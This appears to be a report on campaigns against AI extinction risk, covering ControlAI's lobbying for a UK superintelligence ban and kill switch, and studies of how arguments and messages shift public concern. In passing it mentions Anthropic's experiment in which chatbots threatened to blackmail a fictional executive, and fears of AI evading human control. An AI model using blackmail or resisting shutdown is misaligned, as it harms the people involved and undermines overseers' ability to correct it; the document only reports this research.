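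ControlAI also has much less contact with ministers than the AI industry does. The paper counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. It notes that the comparison is uneven because ControlAI concentrates on politicians outside the government. Those politicians can raise a subject in Parliament, but they can rarely pass a law that ministers oppose.

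### From signatures to a bill

Two supporters of ControlAI obtained debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. In the first, Lord Fairfax asked the government to protect humanity from risks including extinction (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support.

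In the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), the speakers other than the minister split evenly. Five favoured a moratorium or a ban, and four of those five appear on ControlAI's list of supporters. The other five had doubts. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce one. Lord Markham worried that if Western countries stopped, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build superintelligence first. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, and she did not promise a new law.

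In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, with help from ControlAI and support from 11 other MPs. This "kill switch" would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, another ControlAI supporter, later proposed such a power in the House of Lords. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the government rejected the idea.

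On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP outside the government a few minutes to argue for a new law. ControlAI wrote the bill, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can overpower or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Under the bill, anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops such a system could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

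The bill would affect AI companies long before anyone built superintelligence. It treats the ability to hack computers, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction as a step towards superintelligence. Work designed to make a model materially better at any of these could be a crime. Work on AI that does AI research largely by itself could also be a crime, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* think such AI may be close. Politicians who signed ControlAI's much vaguer statement have not agreed to these restrictions.

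More than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords did support the bill in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and wanted Burnham to seek a global agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The letter was a firmer commitment than the statement, but we can't add the 70 to the earlier 125 because some people signed both, including John McDonnell, Arlene Foster, Zac Goldsmith and Robin Butler.

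The government said the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the next debate on it for 13 November. But bills like this rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq said this one was unlikely to progress much further.

### The campaign in other countries

ControlAI uses the same method abroad with even fewer people. By May 2026, one employee in Canada had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, roughly three times as many per month as each British adviser. Canadian parliamentary committees then held several hearings on superintelligence, and by August more than 30 lawmakers supported the campaign. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices.

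ControlAI's total of more than 400 lawmakers probably includes offices where only staff attended. By May, it had met fewer than 300 elected or appointed members in Britain, Canada and the US Congress combined, so the total could only be all lawmakers if ControlAI worked much faster over the summer or met many politicians in Germany.

The German campaign looks less developed. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany calls protection from superintelligence a national security priority but then says what Canada should negotiate, evidently because ControlAI reused its Canadian text.

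### Demonstrations and expert events

Politicians can't easily check what campaigners say about AI, so some groups demonstrate current systems to them. Officials can then see for themselves how well a system writes a deceptive message, for example, or gets around a restriction. Policymakers are also part of the audience for Palisade Research's experiments and the AI Futures Project's role-playing exercise.

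Demonstrations have the same weakness as dramatic videos. The organisers choose the example, and officials may never learn how many attempts failed or how carefully someone prepared the conditions. The details can also change when a politician repeats them. In the January debate, the Bishop of Hereford said that early examples of "super AI" had threatened to blackmail their programmers, but the chatbots in Anthropic's blackmail experiment were ordinary models, and their target was a fictional executive.

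Experts can also speak to politicians in person. Mynet's Turkish report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* describes an event in Westminster the day before Sobel introduced his bill, where Stuart Russell told a small audience, including some MPs, that there was a serious chance of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

### Letters from voters

ControlAI also helps the public contact their representatives through its website. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by May 2026, and lgonza estimates that these directly won 5 to 10 of the 125 supporters, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails may also have helped ControlAI get meetings, which the estimate wouldn't count.

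Politicians pay more attention to messages that take effort. 80,000 Hours cites surveys in which over 90% of US congressional staff said that a visit or a personal email from a voter would help sway an undecided member. Identical emails count for much less, and a message written by AI doesn't show that the sender cares. Online tools that make writing easier therefore also make the messages less persuasive. 80,000 Hours advises people to write in their own words, give their address, make one specific request and ask for a reply. It helps to say directly that the concern is extinction, because an office may otherwise file the letter with complaints about other effects of AI.

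Petitions take even less effort to sign, so they need many signatures. The British government replies to a petition on Parliament's website after 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers debating it after 100,000. One AI petition on the site had 36 signatures at one point while it was still open. Team Human's petition goes to signers' own representatives instead.

### PauseAI and street protests

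PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded to demand a pause in AI training, relies on volunteers rather than professional advisers. They protested outside Microsoft's office in Brussels in May 2023 and a year later organised protests in 13 countries before the AI summit in South Korea. Local groups also write to and meet politicians.

A protest gives journalists something to photograph and shows politicians that some people care enough to give up an afternoon. It can also backfire if few people come. We know of no reliable figures for PauseAI's membership or turnout, so we can't tell whether its protests have grown along with public awareness of the risk. ControlAI has started its own local groups, called Citizens Chapters, which meet to socialise as well as to campaign.

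Much of the public anger about AI concerns problems other than extinction. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* describes Pull the Plug, a grassroots campaign, most visible on social media, for tighter control of AI. A clip connected with the campaign, in which a robot fires a fake gun at someone during a role-play, had more than 300,000 views. A TikTok video about sexual deepfakes made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had 2.2 million likes. Groups that warn about extinction can try to recruit people who are angry about these other problems, but they can't tell lawmakers that all of them support a pause.

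### What may a charity say?

Tax law affects how groups word their appeals. An American charity that receives tax-deductible donations may say as much as it likes about the dangers of AI, but it must limit its lobbying and may not support candidates. Many charities choose a fixed limit on lobbying spending, which is at most $1 million a year. Only a quarter of that may go towards asking the public to lobby. Money spent on a video counts towards the limit if the video asks viewers to tell their senator to vote for a particular bill, but normally not if it only says that superintelligence could kill everyone.

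This may be one reason the Future of Life Institute's advertisements end with a general call to regulate AI. Other kinds of American non-profit can lobby without a spending limit, but their donors usually can't deduct the gifts from their taxes. British charities can campaign for a change in the law if it serves their charitable purpose, but they can't support a political party.

### Did ControlAI influence these politicians?

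Sobel's case is the best evidence of influence. He proposed the kill switch in March 2026, four months before the attack on Hugging Face became public, so the attack can't be why he took up the subject. In September he told the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", and ControlAI makes almost the same claim on its website. Sobel may already have been worried before ControlAI contacted him, but he is unlikely to have introduced such a detailed bill so soon without a group that had written one.

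The attack on Hugging Face then strengthened his argument. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an article he wrote for PoliticsHome that summer, he began his case with the attack and called it an early warning.

Baroness Foster also used language very close to ControlAI's. In the January debate she described superintelligence as "compromising our national security and upending international stability". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes a definition from the March amendment that refers to systems able to "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". She thanked ControlAI at the start of her speech, so the wording probably came from its briefing. Politicians often use such help, and using it doesn't mean their concern is insincere.

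The government's position changed much less. In May, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister answered a question about existential risk by pointing to rules on the use of AI, as Baroness Lloyd had in January. In July another minister spoke of a bill to make regulation support economic growth. Burnham gave his AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings, but nothing links that decision to ControlAI.

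In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence in late September 2026. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* quotes Sanders calling AI an existential threat to humanity. ControlAI advised on the legislation, according to Mynet, but Sanders had already opposed the AI companies for other reasons. In 2025 he wanted to halt data centre construction so that AI would benefit everyone and not just the richest 1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. The attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation had also made a ban easier to propose.

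Sanders and Casar went further than ControlAI wanted. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, their legislation would ban superintelligence and also pause the training of all systems above a certain amount of computing power until a new government department had written safety rules. Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI had shown congressional offices of both parties a draft that would ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue. ControlAI may still have influenced parts of the legislation.

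Both bills were still in committee after the November elections. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs to avoid being blocked, but expects a presidential veto to be much harder to override. That takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so even if they all voted together, they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

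## Does hearing the case change people's minds?

Campaigners who pay for videos, publish books and brief politicians assume that people worry more about AI once they have heard the argument. The best way to test this is to choose at random who hears it, because news events and being asked the same questions more than once then affect both groups equally. Most studies so far have used short texts, though one covered an hour-long public event.

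### An hour with Nate Soares

On 11 March 2026 Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares matched the anonymous answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

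The survey asked attendees a version of AI Impacts' question to researchers about the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but told them to assume that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Both results can be right because the median depends only on the middle answer, the 45th highest of 89. Suppose 44 people had chosen 60% or more before the event, and one more person then moved up from the 40–60% range. The median would jump by 20 points, but the mean would rise by only 20/89, or about 0.2 points. In fact, 29 people chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 didn't change. The mean describes this better than the median, but it is also rough, because a move from 59% to 61% counts as a 20-point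 rise while a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change.

People who knew little about the subject moved most.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The percentages at the top and bottom of the table are based on nine newcomers and two self-described experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the claim that language models may understand human goals better than earlier AI because they learn from human writing. A simpler explanation is that most experts had heard the case before. Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, so some who were impressed may have decided they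 had known very little.

Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those who had known a little. This doesn't show that their new estimates were more accurate.

Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. After the event, 96% agreed. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with this title may be easier to persuade than others, or their views may shift less because they already agree.

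The survey had no control group either, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Attendees knew what the speaker believed, and some may have felt pressure to agree, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the reported average rise is too high. Soares also had an interest in the result, as author of the book, speaker at the event and co-author of the survey report.

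*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, avoids part of this problem. Some participants talk to a chatbot about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, so counterarguments to their conspiracy theory can't explain any change in their beliefs. A talk on another subject could have served the same purpose at Harvard.

### Arguments with and without counterarguments

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her co-author Nathan Young tested short written arguments on people who had not sought them out. They questioned about 570 Americans in four polls, 500 of them in the main one, and Grace published the results in September 2024. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

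One of the arguments, as AI Impacts words it, is that people will build highly competent AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, and that these systems will gain control of the future. In the first poll, participants also saw counterarguments underneath, for example that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

The counterarguments seem to have mattered more than the arguments. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in that first poll, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 gave the same answer. If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the fall was probably real. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. But they compared different polls instead of randomly choosing who saw the counterarguments,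 and only 40 people saw them.

We also don't know why the counterarguments had this effect. Participants may have weighed them and found them strong, or they may have taken any objection as a sign that the argument was weak. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would help separate these explanations. In either case, the effect of a video that presents only the case for danger may shrink or reverse once viewers hear a critic.

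The main poll included no counterarguments, yet participants' estimates hardly changed. Of the 500 participants, about 100 (20%) raised their estimates, 75 (15%) lowered them and 325 (65%) gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. A gap at least this large between the numbers of rises and falls would appear by chance about 7% of the time, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

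Grace and Young also included a dummy argument. They presented it as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It was among the worst at raising estimates, but two real arguments did worse, so some of the changes in estimates must be noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimate more often than people who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot on a slider twice.

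The argument from expert opinion, that experts give human extinction a substantial probability such as 5%, raised estimates least. Before reading anything, participants had given a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%, so the experts' figure may have reassured them, as one commenter pointed out. Campaigners often quote the same kind of figure to show how serious the danger is. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking could easily change in another poll.

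Grace calls the survey small and scrappy and says nobody checked the analysis carefully. But it included a dummy argument to compare the real ones with, unlike the Harvard survey and the Observatory's studies of news items.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran much larger experiments to test whether warnings about extinction make people care less about the harm AI already does, as some critics claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that look interesting.

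Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read nothing. The third experiment repeated questions from the first two.

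| What participants rated | Scale | First result | Result in third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Size of the impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some differences will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only three of the eight results in the table remained clearly significant: both increases in the first row and the +0.18 in the second. The extinction headlines therefore made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 6 or 7% of the scale. On a similar question in the third experiment, answered on a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31, or about 3% of that scale,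 and was no longer significant after the correction.

The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for the critics, but it just missed significance after the correction, and the effect was slightly positive in the third experiment. A small distraction effect is still possible, but Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of one. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The experiments tested individual readers, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they do not show how extinction warnings affect funding, institutions and regulators.

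The increase in perceived danger may come partly from reading anything negative about AI. The extinction headlines also raised concern about immediate harm in the first experiment, and the control group had read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi also admit that their question about capability did not separate how likely a harm is from how bad it would be.

### Do longer texts work better?

A whole article gives readers reasons, which five headlines can't do. Johanna ran an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article about how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version was frightening, one was hopeful and described efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group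 was the control.

In the control group, 2% rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. If each group had about 300 people, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 3.6 percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The frightening article also cut the share who rated the risk extremely low to a third of the control group's. The other two versions raised perceived risk less.

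All three articles also increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no statistically significant difference between them. People who read the frightening or the hopeful article were somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information or talk about AI risk in the next six months, but nobody checked whether they did.

Johanna calls the work highly imperfect, partly because it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out in the comments that the study used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain why one worked better. This objection doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, which shows that a frightening article can noticeably change how people rate the risk a few minutes later.

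In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI as thinking and deciding affects readers' views of it, and found little or no effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave another 100 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, and analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test.

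These readers took a clearly more negative view of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the answers were that many times as probable if the average opinion had changed as if it hadn't. That is overwhelming evidence of a change, but a Bayes factor doesn't measure how large the change was.

Hou and colleagues could not tell whether the warnings changed readers' opinions on the question that matters most for extinction risk, which was whether humans might lose control of AI, for example by becoming unable to turn it off. Readers did lose confidence in safety testing, but they answered different questions about it before and after reading, and the drop may be due to that difference. Participants who read neutral texts answered the same questions and could have served as a comparison, but the researchers analysed only the changes within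 the group that read the warnings.

In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people spent three minutes reading about superintelligence, and 52% became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. This figure is hard to compare with an average because it leaves out anyone who became less concerned. In the AI Impacts survey, 20% of people moved up, but 15% moved down, and the average barely changed.

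### Newcomers and experts

If newcomers change their minds most easily, AI researchers should be a difficult audience. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and randomly gave each of them one of four texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the software pioneer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect.

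Many of these researchers knew little about AI safety. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew the idea better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suspects that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety, and the small effect of the reading gives Field's explanation little support.

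Experiments on other subjects also suggest that familiarity matters. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people to write a story about their own life in a possible future, with an AI system suggesting details. In one experiment's scenario, cuts to science funding led to a 14-month wait for a medical specialist. In the other, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life. Some participants instead read a story by an expert, and others used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

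Writing about the future made the danger feel closer in both experiments, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story. At 0.38, the average writer felt closer to the danger than about 65% of the readers did. But it didn't reliably change opinions about policy. Compared with unrelated writing, it raised support for satellite security by 0.67 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.10, which could be chance. In the science experiment, people who were more familiar with the subject hardly changed their opinion.

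About 48% of participants in each experiment said they knew little about its subject, so familiarity doesn't explain why the results for the two subjects differed. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on opinions about satellite security because the subject is less polarising. They asked different policy questions in the two experiments, which may explain part of the gap.

As more people hear about extinction risk from AI, campaigns will reach fewer people who are new to the idea, and the same video may change fewer minds in 2027 than it would have in 2025. If the subject becomes more polarising, opinions about policy may also become harder to shift. Someone who feels more threatened by AI may still not support a particular law.

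### How large an effect is credible?

A short text plausibly raises the public's average estimate of extinction risk by one to three percentage points. The AI Impacts survey is the only one of these studies that measured this against a dummy argument, and its results allow that the effect may be zero. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that ratings of how dangerous AI is rise by roughly 5% of the scale. A frightening article can have a larger effect, at least for a few minutes. The 12-point rise among Harvard newcomers is better treated as an upper limit for an hour of argument than as a forecast, and the same caution applies to the rises of 4 to 11 points that the Observatory found after news items in April 2023.

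A small average change can hide large changes in a few people. If one reader in twenty raised their estimate by 40 points and nobody else changed theirs, the average would rise by only two points. That result might please a group recruiting volunteers or researchers, but it would do little for a group that needs a majority of voters.

In all the AI studies, participants answered questions within minutes of the reading or the talk. We know of none in which they answered again weeks later, so we don't know how much of the change lasts. We also know of no randomised test of sponsored videos, the Future of Life Institute's advertisements or chatbot conversations about extinction risk. Most of what the groups have spent on reaching mass audiences has gone to methods whose effect on beliefs they haven't measured.

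A useful test would need about 4,900 participants, half watching the video and half watching something unrelated. That would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference if people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a session that took 38 minutes on average. At that rate, 4,900 people would cost about $81,000, roughly half of what 80,000 Hours spent on its *AI 2027* video. Questioning them again a month later would add much less per person, because they wouldn't have to watch anything.

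## Which messages move people to act?

Most experiments on AI warnings have measured what people believe, but someone can believe that AI is dangerous and still choose a candidate based on petrol prices. Campaigners therefore disagree about whether to warn people about extinction or to talk about jobs and children, which more people already care about.

### Many people worry, but few put AI first

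In June 2026, 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 9% felt more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026). The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The campaigns of 2025 and early 2026 had no visible effect on it, even though a growing number of people named AI in the Observatory's awareness surveys. But Pew asked about daily life, not extinction, and its June 2026 survey came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

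Answers to other questions have changed more. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years.

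By the autumn of 2026, pollsters were also asking about control. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in mid-September most Americans worried that AI would harm people on its own initiative, and a larger majority worried that people would use it to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely.

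Few people name AI when asked for their main concern in their own words. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Fewer than 4% named AI. Economic issues came first with 29%, followed by government ethics with 9% and immigration with 7%.

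Gallup, another polling company, asks every month, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People can name more than one. In Gallup (2026), the category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". In July, fewer than 0.5% of about 1,200 adults, or at most five people, gave an answer in this category. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows 1% in each of the next two surveys, after the attack on Hugging Face. Gallup rounds its figures, so a rise from 0.4% to 0.6% would look the same.

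| Problem named | February 2026 | April | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, poor leadership | 29% | 28% | 28% | 30% |
| Immigration | 20% | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| War in the Middle East | under 0.5% | 8% | 3% | 7% |
| Environment, climate change | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Computers, technology | under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | 1% |

This is a very demanding measure. Only 1% named the environment or climate change, and in July only 1% named unemployment, yet politicians don't ignore either issue.

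More people choose AI as an important issue when pollsters offer a list, because the list can include things that would not have occurred to them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *من حرب إيران إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic report based on AFP material, counts AI among five issues that dominated the midterm elections. It cites a September Emerson poll in which the regulation of AI was one of the main influences on people's votes, along with the Iran war, jobs, tariffs, petrol prices and immigration. But EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that AP-NORC found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, and YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation was more important to Americans in October than at any time in the previous four years.

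Voters who call AI important may be thinking of data centres rather than extinction or chatbots. In the Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed any AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

### Seismic's test of 18 messages

The Seismic Foundation, the group of marketing veterans, wanted to know which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The themes were jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

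They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, which works like this:

1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picks the most compelling and the least compelling.
2. The respondent does this 15 times. That makes 15 × 4 = 60 places for messages, so each message appears about 60 ÷ 18 = 3.3 times per person.
3. Across all 1,063 people, each message appears about 3,540 times. Its score depends on how often people picked it as most compelling and how often as least compelling.

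A simple version of the score subtracts the number of "least" picks from the number of "most" picks, then divides the result by the number of times the message appeared. If a message appeared 3,540 times and people picked it as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 600 times, it would score (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.17. Reversing the two counts would give about −0.17. If everyone picked at random, every message would score about zero.

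People who rate messages one at a time often give nearly all of them high marks. MaxDiff avoids this by making them choose.

| Theme | Result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with the least variation between messages | Women, people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
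| Inequality | More often picked as least compelling | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as least compelling | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score | People aged 18 to 24 (fourth of six) |

In their paper's summary, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". But in their detailed results, the theme came last or second-last in most groups and fourth among the youngest adults.

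Three messages are also very few to represent a whole theme. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero. Different messages about extinction might have done better or worse.

### Why might extinction messages do badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations drawn from research on other subjects. They call applying this research to AI "inferential" and admit that they have no direct experiments on AI.

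One explanation is that people avoid thinking about their own death. When a message reminds them of it, they protect themselves by dismissing the message and holding more tightly to what they already believed. On this view, a title as blunt as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracts attention, but people then reject its message.

Seismic's ranking doesn't fit this well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, but they did better than messages about inequality, which don't necessarily do so. Johanna's experiment at Oxford also counts against it, because people who read a frightening article about AI catastrophe rated the risk higher afterwards, not lower.

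Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose the longest task an AI system can do alone takes a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. After four months it is two hours. Someone who expects it to keep growing by one hour every four months will predict ten hours after three years, but nine doublings give 512 hours. A person who makes this mistake will think superintelligence is much further away than the trend implies.

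This could explain why people feel no urgency, but it explains the ranking less convincingly, because mass unemployment from AI also depends on rapid progress. Americans don't seem to consider extinction especially unlikely either. Participants in the AI Impacts survey gave a higher median estimate of its likelihood than researchers had, even before reading any arguments.

The best explanation is that people respond to dangers they can connect with their own lives. Most people have had a job or know a child, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues also use this to explain the reaction to news about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the open letters and the Bletchley Park summit, then rose in August 2025 with news of one such death. Searches jump with any big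 story, so the rise is weak evidence of lasting interest.

People also respond to messages about harms that don't threaten them directly. People over 65 responded strongly to messages about jobs, though most of them have presumably retired, and people without children ranked messages about children second. Two other polls suggest the same. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, but *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete. It may be enough for people to be able to picture the harm happening to somebody.

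Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which changed public opinion about nuclear war even though no such war had happened. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, extinction messages may work better now than they did in October 2025, because the attack on Hugging Face nine months later gave people a real case to picture, though it did far less damage than the bombing of Hiroshima.

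People might also pick the extinction message as least compelling because they feel powerless rather than because they doubt it, a simpler explanation that Seismic didn't test. They can easily imagine a law that protects children from chatbots, but they may not see how signing a petition could prevent superintelligence.

### From a ranking to an action

In a MaxDiff test, one theme has to come last, even if all six are persuasive. Seismic had no control group that saw no message, so its results can't show whether the extinction messages made people more or less willing to act, or had no effect.

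Poll results also depend on how people are asked to answer. In the AP-NORC poll, people rated each goal separately, and about as many called human control of AI highly important as said the same of protecting workers. They might well have put workers first if they had been forced to choose. Part of the difference may also come from the wording, since "human control" is a much milder phrase than human extinction.

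Jobs scored highest of the themes Trippenbach and colleagues tested, but that theme might produce fewer letters than its score suggests. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. The researchers didn't record whether anyone signed or wrote anything.

An average can also hide a small group that feels strongly. Suppose a million people see each of two messages. The first mildly appeals to nearly everybody, and one person in 1,000 writes to a politician. The second puts most people off, but one in 200 writes. The second would lose a MaxDiff test but bring in 5,000 letters, compared with 1,000 for the first.

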